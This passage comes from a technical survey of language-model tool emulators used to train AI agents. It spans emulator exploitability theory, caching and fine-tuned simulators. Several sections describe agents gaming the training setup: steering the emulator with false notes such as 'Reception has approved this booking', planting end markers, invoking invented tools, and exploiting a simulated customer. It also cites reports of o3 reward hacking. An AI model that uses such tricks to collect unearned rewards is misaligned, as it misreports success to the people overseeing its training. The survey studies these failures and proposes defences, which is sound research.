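| A query for an answer in the emulator's prompt | A search for "the room this guest finally booked" | Finds nothing | Returns the room from a recorded conversation |

Many emulators do not block these channels. For example, the emulator in *PhGPO* reads the agent's arguments and decides when a rollout ends. Stripping old end markers from the history would also remove any that the agent had planted in an earlier call, but Li and colleagues describe no such step for the current call's arguments. The emulator could therefore read a marker there and copy it.

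Tang and colleagues include the user's intent in the emulator's prompt. The emulator can therefore infer which response would complete the task, and a false claim by the agent supporting that response fits the rest of the prompt well.

In the tissue-box example from ALFWorld, a prompted emulator accepted an unsupported command, and it might do the same with an invented tool.

Li and colleagues instruct Simia-RL's emulator to return related results from a reference conversation whenever it finds any. A vague query might therefore reveal a stored answer that the agent could get from the real tool only after several correct calls.

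### How training finds wording that works

An agent can learn to steer an emulator without intending to deceive it. This only requires that the agent's wording varies during training and that the reward depends on that wording.

Suppose the hotel is full and every booking should fail. The emulator wrongly confirms 5 percent of bookings with an ordinary note, but 40 percent of those with a note that mentions an approval. A judge rewards every confirmation. The agent happens to mention an approval in one in ten attempts, perhaps as a careless summary of the user's request. In a large group of attempts, the mean reward is 0.085 and the standard deviation is 0.28. Under GRPO, attempts that mention an approval have an average advantage of +1.13, while the others average −0.13. Training therefore makes the approval note more common, even though it fails more often than it works.

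The points that *PhGPO* gives for error-free output would reward this kind of wording even without a judge.

The risk depends heavily on what assigns the reward. If a program checks a real booking list at the end, a false confirmation earns nothing. A language model that judges the transcript receives both the false confirmation and the agent's own claims. Using the same model as emulator and judge, as Simia-RL does, increases the risk because it is likely to make the same mistakes in both roles. If a note fools the emulator in 30 percent of attempts and independently fools an unrelated judge in 30 percent, it fools both in 9 percent. If the judge fails in exactly the same cases as the emulator, the note fools both in 30 percent.

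### An early case in a video game

Agents exploited simulators before language-model emulators existed. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a small controller inside a learned model of a level from the game Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. The controller learned to extinguish incoming fireballs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a retrospective, points out that the real game has no such move. The controller was a tiny network trained by an evolutionary algorithm, so there is no reason to think it planned to cheat.

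Ha and Schmidhuber explain in the conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), that such policies usually reach states far from the model's training data, where its predictions are wrong. Strange notes in a booking call are probably just as rare in an emulator's training text.

They also varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's predictions are. At a low temperature of 0.1, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the player did. Policies trained there achieved the perfect score of 2,100 most of the time but did worse than random play in the real game. This failure differs from the extinguished fireballs because the player's moves did not cause it. An emulator that confirms every booking fails in this way, while one that confirms only bookings with a certain note is closer to the fireball case.

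Raising the temperature made it harder for the controller to find a policy that relied on the model's errors, but too much randomness made the simulated game too difficult for the controller to learn anything.

### When an emulator is exploitable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let $J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect in an environment with transition model $\mathcal{T}$, with later rewards discounted. A transition model gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. The real model $\mathcal{T}$ and the emulator's model $\mathcal{T}'$ are exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

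$$J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi') > J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi)$$

In words, the emulator ranks two policies in the opposite order from the real service.

An example based on one of the paper's proofs shows how a small error can do this. A session earns 1 point for each step it stays open, and each point counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. In the real service, action A always keeps the session open, while action B has a 10 percent chance of closing it permanently. The emulator swaps the effects of the two actions.

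| Policy | Real service | Emulator |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 5.26 |
| Always B | 5.26 | 10 |

The value 10 is $1/(1-0.9)$. For the policy that risks closing the session, each further point also has only a 90 percent chance of arriving, so the value is $1/(1-0.9 \times 0.9) = 5.26$. The emulator's prediction is off by only 10 percentage points at any single step, but training in it would select the policy that earns about half as much in the real service.

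According to the paper's main theorem, this kind of reversal is almost unavoidable if the set of possible policies includes some policy together with all slight variations of its action probabilities. The emulator can then be exploited unless it ranks all policies in exactly the real order, or one of the two environments gives every policy the same value. This is because some small change to a policy will raise its value in the emulator and lower it in reality, unless the two values always rise and fall together. Restricting training to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help.

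A false booking confirmation usually changes the ranking of policies, but some errors are harmless under this definition. In the weather example from Tang and colleagues, a wrong temperature leaves the ranking unchanged as long as the reward doesn't depend on whether the temperature is correct.

The theorem shows only that a reversed pair of policies exists, not that training will find one or that the difference is large. It also assumes a finite environment whose state the agent can fully observe. A language model probably can't adjust its behaviour independently in every possible situation, as the theorem's set of policies requires. For finite sets of policies, the paper doesn't settle when a useful but imperfect model can avoid exploitation.

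### How far an agent can safely plan

Because exact agreement is so rare, the paper also defines a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A reversal counts only if both environments prefer their favoured policy by more than $\varepsilon$. Let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance between the real and emulated next-step probabilities, taken over all states and actions. It ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with nothing in common. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, no such reversal exists if the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, is at most

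$$H(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

For a tolerance of 1 point, the formula gives these safe horizons:

| Largest error $\delta$ | Safe horizon in steps |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 32.6 |
| 0.01 | 11.0 |
| 0.1 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 2.0 |

A simpler and stricter rule from the paper is to keep the horizon below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$. Under that rule, doubling the horizon requires cutting the error to a quarter.

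Steering matters here because $\delta$ measures the worst error rather than the average. An emulator might answer 99.9 percent of ordinary calls correctly and still confirm a booking at a full hotel whenever it reads a certain note. That one error makes $\delta$ equal to 1, and the formula then guarantees almost nothing beyond a single step. The numbers don't apply directly to agents that receive one reward at the end of a rollout, but any guarantee based on the worst call has the same problem.

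### Training the simulator against a policy that looks for its errors

If policies look for a simulator's worst errors, developers can train the simulator to remove those errors first. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, treat this as a game between two players. One player chooses a policy $\pi$ whose value in the simulator $\widehat{M}$ differs as much as possible from its value in the real environment $M$. The other changes the simulator to reduce that difference:

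$$\min_{\widehat{M}} \max_{\pi} \left| V_{\pi}(M) - V_{\pi}(\widehat{M}) \right|$$

Ordinary training minimises average prediction error on recorded data. Dann and colleagues note that a simulator can be 99 percent accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly.

Searching all policies directly would be too expensive, so their method alternates between three steps:

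1. A critic network learns to tell real transitions from simulated ones, which gives an estimate of the simulator's error for each state and action.
2. A data-collecting policy acts in the real environment and receives that error as its reward, so it learns to go where the simulator is most wrong.
3. The simulator trains on the new data, and the cycle repeats.

They prove that the worst gap in value is at most a constant times the largest total error that any policy could collect in the second step. The constant depends on how sharply a policy's value can change between similar states. This turns the search for an exploit into a standard reinforcement learning problem.

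In one demonstration, an agent must pass through a narrow gap in a wall while wind pushes it downwards. Data from random movement rarely covers the gap, so the first simulator gets the wind wrong there. The critic detects this error, and the next rounds collect data mainly around the gap.

On five simulated control tasks, such as a swinging pendulum and a hopping robot, the method reduced prediction error in the most sensitive regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. For the pendulum, the average error rose while the error in the sensitive region fell, which is the trade-off the method is designed to make. The comparison simulator was trained only on the initial data, which was chosen to underrepresent those regions, so part of the improvement probably comes from better data rather than from the game.

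A second experiment is fairer because both methods collected a million real steps. New policies trained only in the new method's simulators came close to the best real performance on all four tasks, while those trained only in the ordinary method's simulators failed on three.

None of the experiments involved a language agent. In the hotel example, the adversarial policy would search for notes that make the emulator and the booking system respond differently, and the emulator would then train on the booking system's responses. This would require many calls to a real service or a test copy, and avoiding such calls was a main reason for building the emulator. The method also needs a way to measure how much two responses differ, which is harder to define for text than for the position of a robot's leg.

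*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a related method that takes fewer resources, for agents that propose AI research experiments. A language model predicts the outcomes from records of past experiments in its prompt. The researchers run a few of the current policy's top-rated proposals and add the real outcomes to the records. False high scores end up among the top-rated proposals, so the corrections go to the predictions that most need checking. The paper also describes WMRL, which rescales the predicted outcomes with a monotone function fitted to real results. Rescaling can correct predictions that are consistently too high, but it preserves their order, so it can't correct a reversed ranking.

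### Evidence from language agents

Nobody seems to have published a measured case of an agent that learned to steer an emulated tool through the arguments it passes. This may only mean that few researchers have looked, because a test would have to send the agent's exact calls to both the emulator and the real service. Agents do exploit other weaknesses in their environments. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites reports by the evaluator METR that OpenAI's o3 engaged in reward hacking in tasks with tools.

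Reinforcement learning can find wording that influences a language model. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained a model to write realistic dialogue, with a 3-billion-parameter model as the judge. The trained model learned to write overlong replies, repeat recent turns word for word and offer several alternative replies in parentheses. Filters stopped some of the simpler tricks, but a reward based on length led to new ones. All of these tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training. Because the target was a judge, the result doesn't show that an agent would learn to influence an emulator in the same way.

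The closest evidence about simulated environments involves a simulated user. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained agents with tools that run on a real database while DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, once with the customer at a temperature of 0.1, which makes its replies predictable, and once at 1.0. The agent with the predictable customer earned higher rewards sooner. In tests on shop tasks, its score didn't fall when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, but with GPT-4.1 it peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained at 1.0 earned lower rewards in training, but its score with GPT-4.1 remained stable or improved and eventually overtook the other agent's.

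Zeng and colleagues conclude that the first agent had learned to exploit the customer's predictable phrasing, for example by drawing out extra hints. A simpler explanation also fits the scores. The agent may have become used to one customer's style and done worse with another, without manipulating either. Rewards in this system depend on the final database, so a persuaded customer could help the agent only indirectly, whereas a persuaded tool emulator could itself report that the agent had succeeded.

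Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, provide evidence on the other side. They trained a model to write plans for getting the best result under a set of regulations, such as tax or securities rules. Gemini 3 Flash read each plan, translated it into actions from a fixed list, worked out their effects and scored the outcome. This setup seems ideal for steering, since the same model interprets free text and determines the reward.

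To test whether the plans merely appealed to the simulator, Liu and colleagues formed 441 pairs of plans written for the same prompt at the same stage of training, each with one plan that had scored points and one that had not. They showed the policy model each pair in both orders and asked which plan the simulator would rate higher. The model was right 53.7 percent of the time, barely above chance. It tended to choose whichever plan came first, so its accuracy was 66.0 percent when the successful plan was first and 41.5 percent when it was second.

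The test shows that the policy model can't reliably identify what the simulator rewards. It doesn't rule out steering, because training can reinforce a phrase that the model couldn't identify when asked. The content of the plans is stronger evidence against steering, because a plan that gained its score only through persuasive wording would be unlikely to match a real loophole. In 32 environments based on real regulations, the trained model rediscovered 61 percent of the loopholes that regulators later closed, and 91 percent of its strategies matched one of them.

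The researchers also asked people whether the simulator had interpreted 64 plans reasonably. The annotators accepted 89.8 percent of the interpretations. An agent could exploit the remaining errors if misread plans earned more than correctly read ones.

### Defences and their limits

A developer can remove some of the agent's influence by limiting the text that reaches the emulator. In `book_room`, a field that accepts only a clock time could replace the free-text note about a late arrival. Alternatively, since the real hotel only stores the note, ordinary software could store it and keep it out of the emulator's prompt. Neither solution works for a search query or an email, where the response depends on what the text means. An agent trained only with typed fields also gets no practice in writing good notes.

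Program checks can handle calls that don't need a language model's judgement. A short program can reject `add_room` because no such tool exists, and reject a booking when the stored room count is zero, no matter how persuasive the note is. Trace2Env runs its check after the model responds, which protects the agent only if the software also replaces a rejected response. LOGIGEN goes further and has the database itself block any change that violates a rule. Each rule takes work to write and test, and once a service has enough of them, there is little need for a language model to emulate it.

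Developers can also mark the agent's text as data, for example by placing it in a separate field and telling the emulator never to follow instructions in it. This should stop some crude commands, but it does less against false claims. "Reception has approved this booking", for example, contains no instruction and could plausibly appear in a note. The emulator still reads the marked text, and during reinforcement learning the agent can try thousands of wordings until one works despite the marking.

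Keeping answers out of the prompt is more reliable, since an emulator can't reveal them if it never received them. But it also leaves the emulator with less grounding. Simia-RL's emulator, for instance, would have to invent more of its data without the reference conversation. A reasonable compromise is to supply the hotel's initial state but leave out the recorded solution and the final state that earns the reward. Even then, the emulator could reveal parts of the initial state that the real tool would hide.

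Varying the emulator makes it harder for an agent to learn to rely on one trick. LOGIGEN's results support a higher temperature, at least for simulated users, and Zeng and colleagues suggest using several models but have not yet tested this. Wording that works on all the models would still earn rewards. More randomness also makes the emulated service less consistent, and an agent can't learn much if a hotel's room count changes between identical searches.

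Another option is to give suspicious rollouts less influence on training. In robotics, *HaWMPO* (2026) uses a separate model to estimate how unreliable each simulated rollout is and adjusts the GRPO reward accordingly. It outperformed earlier methods on a set of simulated robot tasks. The detector relies on hand-designed signals, such as inconsistent depth in the predicted images, and may miss other kinds of errors. A text emulator would need different signals, and a fluent but false confirmation contains few of them.

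The most direct defence is to run the replay test throughout training, in the real service or a test copy. Developers should include the rollouts with the highest rewards, because successful exploits tend to be among them. If no real service is available, developers can test the agent with an emulator based on a different model, much as Zeng and colleagues did with the simulated customer. This would expose tricks that work on only one of the models but miss wording that works on both.

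## Caches and real records that constrain the emulator

An emulator can disrupt training by answering the same call differently each time, even if the agent does nothing to steer it. Developers can prevent this with a cache, which stores each response and returns it when the agent repeats the call. They can also give the emulator records from the real service, so that it has less to invent.

### Why repeatability matters in training

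Suppose an agent attempts the hotel task four times and begins each attempt with the same call to `search_rooms`. The real hotel service would return the same answer each time. An emulator that isn't given the room count might return "available" twice and "sold out" twice. The agent books a room in two attempts and tells the user that the hotel is full in the other two. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the GRPO advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

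The agent responded sensibly to what it read in every attempt, so these advantages don't measure how well it acted. The search call is the same in all four attempts, so the two increases and two decreases in its probability roughly cancel. But later tokens differ, and this update makes the agent less likely to report honestly that a hotel is full. If the attempts also differ trivially, such as in the wording of a thought before the search, training reinforces whatever wording came before the lucky answers. Such errors tend to average out over many groups, but they slow learning. If the answers were consistent, all four attempts would earn the same reward and the group would leave the agent unchanged.

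Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* that random variation in the emulator's answer to an early call changes the rest of the rollout. The same call in the same situation can therefore be rewarded in one attempt and penalized in another.

### StableToolBench's virtual server

The common design for combining a cache with an emulator comes from StableToolBench. The virtual server that Guo and colleagues built for the benchmark handles each call in up to three steps:

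1. It looks for the call in a cache. The key, which identifies an entry, consists of the tool's category, the tool, the API name and the arguments. If the key matches, the server returns the stored response.
2. If there is no match, the server calls the real API.
3. If the real API is unavailable, GPT-4 Turbo writes a response from the documentation and up to five real calls to the same API.

The server then saves the new response, whether it came from the API or the emulator, and returns it whenever the same call comes in again.

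The cache started with call histories from an earlier benchmark, ToolBench, and grew as the researchers ran new experiments. In February 2024, after they filtered out invalid records, it held 164,980 responses, 83 percent of them from the new experiments. They kept some error responses for realism.

To test the server, Guo and colleagues disabled 10, 20 or 50 percent of the working tools. Agents' scores fell considerably without the virtual server, but with it the changes stayed within normal variation even when half the tools were down. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the test without the server used one group of tasks, while the test with it averaged over six, which smooths out fluctuations. Stable scores also needn't be accurate, since an emulator that confirmed every booking would keep an agent's score stable too.

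Guo and colleagues also varied the emulator, switching between two versions of GPT-4 Turbo and between temperatures of 0.1 and 1. Each agent's score changed by at most about four points.

They then froze the cache at three stages and measured how many calls it could answer:

| Agents | Starting cache | Cache with 92% of its final entries | Final cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four whose earlier runs had helped fill the cache | 12% | 35–36% | 97% |
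| Four using newer models | 11–12% | 35% | 76–91% |

The last 8 percent of cache entries more than doubled the hit rate, presumably because they came from recent runs on the same test tasks. The high final hit rates are therefore weak evidence of how well the cache would work on new tasks, or for an agent whose behaviour changes during training. Most of that agent's unfamiliar calls would still go to the API or the emulator.

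A year later, *CRITICTOOL* adopted the same order of cache, real API, then emulator, with GPT-4o as the emulator. It used this setup to get responses to deliberately incorrect tool calls. Only 18.63 percent of the resulting error data passed manual filtering, a check that a cache filled automatically during training does not get.

### A table of past calls in the prompt

SynthAgent, the training system that Lyu and colleagues built, puts the cache inside the emulator's prompt. For each task it keeps a table

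$$\mathcal{M} = \{(u_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{M}, \qquad u_i = (\text{tool}_i, \text{arguments}_i)$$

where $u_i$ is an earlier call and $y_i$ the response to it. When the agent makes a valid call, the emulator looks for an entry with the same meaning and reuses its response. If it finds none, it writes a new response, which the system adds to the table. The model does both in a single pass.

This works because the table stays small. SynthAgent invents a separate set of tools for every task, so a call only has to agree with earlier calls in the same task. Sixteen attempts with ten calls each could produce at most 160 entries, and the average after training was only 30, which suggests that most calls repeated an earlier one. The whole table therefore fits in the prompt and the system needs no search engine to find relevant entries. (DreamGym, which trains agents in a learned world model, retrieves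 similar past interactions from a replay buffer instead.)

Lyu and colleagues write that the table significantly improves training stability. Their agents improved on benchmarks with working tools, but no experiment compares training with and without the table, so its contribution is unknown.

The table could also miss some repeats. If several attempts run in parallel, two of them may make the same new call before either response reaches the table. The emulator might then return "available" for one and "sold out" for the other, the kind of contradiction the table should prevent. A developer could avoid this by making the second call wait until the first response is stored.

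### Exact and semantic matching

StableToolBench matches calls exactly, while SynthAgent matches them by meaning. Exact matching is fast and predictable, and each match saves a model call. But `search_rooms("2026-12-11")` and `search_rooms("11 December 2026")` count as different calls, so the emulator may give them different answers. *TVCACHE* (Kumar, Kataria and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a cache for real tools. In its video tasks, tools that take free-text questions had the lowest hit rates because agents rarely phrase a question the same way twice. Tools that take segment numbers had higher hit rates.

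Semantic matching handles rewording, but it can treat different requests as equal. For example, it might match "a room for two" with "two rooms" and return the wrong price. SynthAgent's version also saves no computation, because the model has to run on every call. For dates and other typed arguments, a program can recognize many equivalent values by converting them to a standard format before an exact lookup.

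*CacheRL* (Islam, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 4 billion parameters entirely on cached tool results, without an emulator to fill the gaps. For each tool call, the system first looks for an exact match in the cache, then for a similar call, and otherwise returns a best-effort result, which may be generic. An agent that searches for rooms on Saturday might therefore get Friday's rooms if the cache contains only Friday.

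An agent that receives rooms for the wrong day can't give the right final answer, so Islam and colleagues adjust the reward based on the quality of the match. A language model's judgement of the final answer counts fully after an exact match, but after an approximate one, more of the reward comes from fixed rules that score the agent's tool use. Removing this adjustment lowered performance by 17.2 percent.

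Even so, reinforcement learning improved the model little beyond supervised fine-tuning. About half of the rollouts received inexact results, and Islam and colleagues attribute the plateau to the cache's limited fidelity. An emulator could have returned results for the correct day in the Saturday search, but it would have had to invent the rooms.

### Stale answers after a booking

A more serious flaw affects any cache that identifies a call by its tool and arguments alone. Suppose the agent searches for hotel rooms on Friday, books the last one and searches again. The second search has the same key as the first, so the cache returns the old result, which still shows one free room. The second search never reaches the emulator, so even an emulator that tracks state well can't account for the booking.

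Kumar and colleagues give the equivalent example for programming. An agent reads a file, changes it and reads it again, but the cache returns the original text. The agent may conclude that its change failed and make it again.

If several attempts share the cache, stale answers can also pass from one to another. One attempt might book the room and then search for the first time, which stores "sold out". Another attempt that hasn't booked anything would then find the hotel full. SynthAgent's table could produce this error too, because its entries record the call and response but not the state. Trace2Env avoids it by giving each attempt its own memory of earlier calls.

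The most obvious fix is to cache only lookups. *ToolCaching* (Zhai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this for deployed agents. A language model labels each request as a request for information or a command, and the system never caches commands. Each request needs its own label because the same tool can do both. A messaging tool, for example, can read and send messages. The model's labels were nearly 90 percent accurate. If it mistook a booking for a lookup, the cache would answer a second, identical booking with the first confirmation.

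If commands are not cached, the emulator evaluates every booking, but repeating an earlier search after the booking still returns a stale answer from the cache. Zhai and colleagues also give entries an expiry time, by default 60 seconds for real-time data and an hour for static knowledge. This suits deployed agents because the world changes over time. In training, the agent's own calls change the state, and an agent can book a room and search again within a minute. The cache would have to delete its stored searches as soon as a booking succeeds.

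Another repair adds a state version to the cache key. Within one rollout, a counter that goes up after every booking or cancellation is enough. The counter fails if rollouts share the cache, because one rollout may have booked a Friday room and another a Saturday room, and both would be at version 1. The key then has to identify the changes themselves.

TVCACHE does this by storing calls in a tree. Each path from the root is a sequence of calls from an earlier rollout, and the cache returns a stored result only if the agent's entire sequence matches a path. The search after the booking has a different history from the first search, so it can't receive the old answer. But two rollouts stop sharing results once they differ in a single call, even a lookup that changes nothing.

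Developers can therefore mark calls that don't change the state, and TVCACHE leaves them out of the comparison. Kumar and colleagues prove that this is safe if the marks are correct and a tool's response depends only on the state and the arguments. Removing the marked calls from the history then leaves the state unchanged, so the next call must return the same result. By default, TVCACHE treats every call as changing the state.

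| What identifies a cached search | Answer after the last room is booked | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and arguments | Old: one room | Stale after any change |
| The same, with an expiry time | Old until the entry expires | A rollout can change the state within seconds |
| All earlier calls | New | Few matches once rollouts diverge |
| Earlier calls that change the state | New | Needs a correct label for every call |
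| The stored state itself | New | Needs a correct stored state |

The last option works well for small services. For the hotel, the key could include just the room count and prices, since `search_rooms` reads nothing else. Including all four stored fields would cause unnecessary cache misses. For example, a booking followed by a cancellation restores the room count but adds two lines to the log, so the full state no longer matches.

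In TVCACHE's experiments, average hit rates ranged from 14 to 25 percent for terminal tasks, where almost any command may change the state. They reached 33 percent for database queries and 64 percent for video questions, where only two of the six tools change the state. Training rewards stayed close to those in runs without a cache. These results come from real tools. When TVCACHE finds no match, it can run the tool in a copy of the right sandbox, whereas an emulator would have to write a new response, with the usual risks of emulation.

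### How a cache preserves invented answers

Caching makes an emulator's responses repeatable but not necessarily correct. If the emulator invents a price of 90 euros for a room that costs 120, repeating the search returns 90 every time. StableToolBench's server checks the cache before it calls the real API, so if the API was down during the first search and works again the next day, the server still returns the invented price.

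Stored answers can also contradict each other. A search might show one free room while a separate call for room details shows that the hotel is full. The cache then repeats both answers, because it only matches a new call to an identical earlier one and never checks whether the answers to different calls agree.

In reinforcement learning, caching an emulator's error changes the harm it does. Suppose a hotel is full, but the emulator wrongly confirms a booking in one of eight attempts. That attempt gets a large advantage. If all eight attempts share a cached false confirmation, their rewards are equal and the group provides no training signal. But the cache returns the same false answer in every later round, so an agent that discovers it can rely on it.

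Free-text arguments make such discoveries easier. If the emulator wrongly confirms 5 percent of bookings and the key includes the `notes` field, every new note gives the agent another chance at a false confirmation. With 20 different notes and independent errors, the chance of at least one is 64 percent. The cache then stores that confirmation, and the agent can get it again every time by repeating the note word for word. Since the real hotel ignores the note when it checks for a room, the developer can leave the note out of the key.

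A developer can limit the damage by recording where each cache entry came from. Real responses can then replace emulated ones as soon as the service is available, and the emulator's prompt can use only real responses as examples. Checking a new response against the stored state before caching it also helps, because an error that reaches the cache affects many rollouts.

### When the real service is random

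Some real services return different answers to the same call, and a cache hides this variation. Gupta (2026) shows in *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates* that hiding it can push training in the wrong direction, even if every cached answer is valid.

Suppose an agent can book an ordinary room, which always earns 0.9, or try for a last-minute deal, which earns 1 with 80 percent probability and 0 otherwise. The deal earns only 0.8 on average, so training should favour the ordinary room. But if all attempts in a group share one cached outcome for the deal, the deal beats the room by 0.1 in 80 percent of groups and loses by 0.9 in the other 20 percent. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so a win by 0.1 counts as much as a loss by 0.9, and training favours the deal because it wins more often.

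In Gupta's model, the expected update under sharing and the correct gradient are

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{shared}}] = S_G(p)\,\bigl[\Pr(Y > c) - \Pr(Y < c)\bigr], \qquad J' = p(1-p)(\mu - c)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the agent tries the deal, $Y$ is the deal's random reward with mean $\mu$, and $c$ is the fixed reward for the room. $S_G(p)$ is a positive number that depends on the group size $G$ and on $p$. In the example, the bracket is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, while $\mu - c$ is $-0.1$, so the signs are opposite. The table gives the expected updates for an agent that tries the deal half the time. Positive values favour the deal, which is the wrong choice.

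| Attempts per group | Separate outcomes | Shared outcome | Either, without dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.187 | +0.242 | −0.019 |
| 8 | +0.112 | +0.278 | −0.022 |
| 16 | +0.006 | +0.290 | −0.023 |
| 64 | −0.079 | +0.298 | −0.025 |

With groups of up to 16 attempts, GRPO's update points in the wrong direction even without a cache, so sharing a cached outcome across attempts worsens an existing bias. Larger groups correct the bias only if each attempt draws its own outcome. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation gives the right direction with or without a cache.

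The calculation covers a single decision between two options, and Gupta trained no language model. It matters for services that are random by nature, such as an unreliable connection. It isn't a reason to avoid caching the hotel's availability, because a real hotel would also give all attempts in a group the same answer.

Gupta's model draws a new outcome for every group, whereas a permanent cache would fix the deal's success or failure for all of training. Refreshing the cache between groups therefore seems a sensible compromise for emulators that have to guess. All attempts in a group face the same hotel, but over many groups the agent encounters both full and available hotels.

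### OpenAI's emulator with access to real records

An emulator can use real records as evidence for new responses, whereas a cache can return only what it has stored. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, June 2026) describes an emulator with unusually extensive access to such records. The researchers use it to evaluate models before release, not to train agents.

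Their method has the new model continue real conversations that began with an older model, and the researchers count how often the new model misbehaves. This is difficult for coding agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and network services. Recreating these is often impractical, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the evaluation is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.4 emulate the tools. They tested this approach on a sample of about 120,000 rollouts in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding agent.

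The emulator had four aids:

- **The original rollout.** If the new agent repeats a call, the emulator can return the recorded result, and for a similar call it can adapt one. The record also includes real failures, such as a service that was briefly down.
- **The code repository**, restored to its state at the time. The emulator can run commands there if they don't need the network or other outside systems.
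- **A database of tool calls and responses** from other conversations, which shows what a tool's output typically looks like.
- **Read-only connections** to network services, so the emulator can look up current information without changing anything.

To measure realism, the researchers gave a second GPT-5.4 model pairs of rollouts with the same beginning. One continued with real tools and the other with emulated ones, and the model had to pick the real one. Without the aids, it picked the emulated rollout in 11.6 percent of pairs. With all four, it did so in 49.5 percent, about what guessing would produce. Each aid they tested helped on its own, and the benefits were cumulative.

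The result shows that this discriminator could no longer tell the rollouts apart, not that the emulated responses were correct. A false but plausible test result could pass unnoticed. The emulator and the discriminator were also based on the same model and may share blind spots, although the researchers spent eight rounds improving both prompts in turn. The agent was GPT-5.4 in the real rollouts and GPT-5.5 in the emulated ones, so the discriminator may have reacted partly to differences between the agents.

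Human judges can be even easier to convince. Guo and colleagues showed three annotators real and emulated responses for 70 APIs, and the annotators often found the emulated ones more realistic, even though the emulator had only documentation and a few example calls.

Williams and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing agents' behaviour. When GPT-5.4 continued its own earlier conversations with emulated tools, it misbehaved in each category about as often as it had with real ones. This comparison tests whether the emulator preserves the behaviour that the evaluation measures, and a similar test would be useful for a training environment.

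Not all of the aids would carry over to reinforcement learning. Training encourages the agent to try different paths, and Williams and colleagues note that the original rollout helps less when the new agent departs from it. The rollout may also contain the solution, which the emulator could reveal. Read-only connections would bring back the delays and rate limits that emulation was supposed to avoid. The restored repository is the easiest aid to justify for training because commands run in it return real results, but those commands are executed rather than emulated.

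## General models compared with models trained to simulate tools

A developer can fine-tune a model on real records instead of supplying them with every call. The resulting simulator stores part of its knowledge of the service in its parameters, so it can be much smaller than a general-purpose model. This works best when the simulator was trained on many real responses from the service it imitates, and the advantage is much smaller for unfamiliar tools.

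### How a simulator learns from recorded calls

Each training example pairs an input $x$, which contains the instructions, the tool's description and the agent's call, with the response $y$ that the tool returned. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{j} \log M_{\theta}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

where $y_j$ is the $j$-th token of the response and $y_{<j}$ stands for the tokens before it. Only the response's tokens count towards the loss. *Seer* (2026), which describes a simulator for web searches and page visits, notes that the model therefore learns what tools return and not which action to take. Agent fine-tuning counts only the agent's tokens instead.

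In a hotel confirmation, most tokens are punctuation and field names that never change, so a model can reduce much of its loss just by learning the format. Training also can't supply information that is missing from the input. Suppose 80 percent of the recorded bookings succeeded and nothing in the input indicates whether a room is free. The model then minimizes its loss by assigning a probability of 80 percent to a confirmation. At a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, it would confirm every booking.

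The four main examples differ greatly in size and data:

| Simulator | Parameters | Training data | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorAPI (March 2025) | 7 billion | 95,272 calls and responses, mostly from real APIs | Fine-tuning | Much closer to real responses than general models for known APIs |
| GTM (December 2025) | 1.5 billion | Synthetic calls to over 20,000 tools | Fine-tuning | Nearly matched real search in agent training, failed on an unfamiliar tool |
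| EnvSimBench model (2026) | 4 billion | 6,230 calls executed in code | Fine-tuning | 45.3% of states correct, against 42.3% for the best general model |
| Qwen-AgentWorld (June 2026) | 35 and 397 billion | Over 10 million recorded rollouts | Continued pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | 58.7 on AgentWorldBench, against 58.3 for GPT-5.4 |

### Learning from real responses

For MirrorAPI, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (*StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, 2025) collected calls to APIs on RapidAPI, a public marketplace. They had a language model describe realistic uses for each working API and then write 200 calls to suit them. They sent these calls to the real servers and recorded the responses.

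They removed most of the failed calls, many of which reflected temporary outages or outdated documentation. But they kept about 10,000 calls that failed because of their arguments, such as a missing field or an invalid value, so that the simulator could learn to reject them. They also used GPT-4o to remove responses that contradicted the documentation. As a result, the simulator matches its documentation more consistently than the real marketplace does, where agents encounter badly documented services. GPT-4o also wrote additional examples modelled on real ones, partly to provide more data for APIs with few records.

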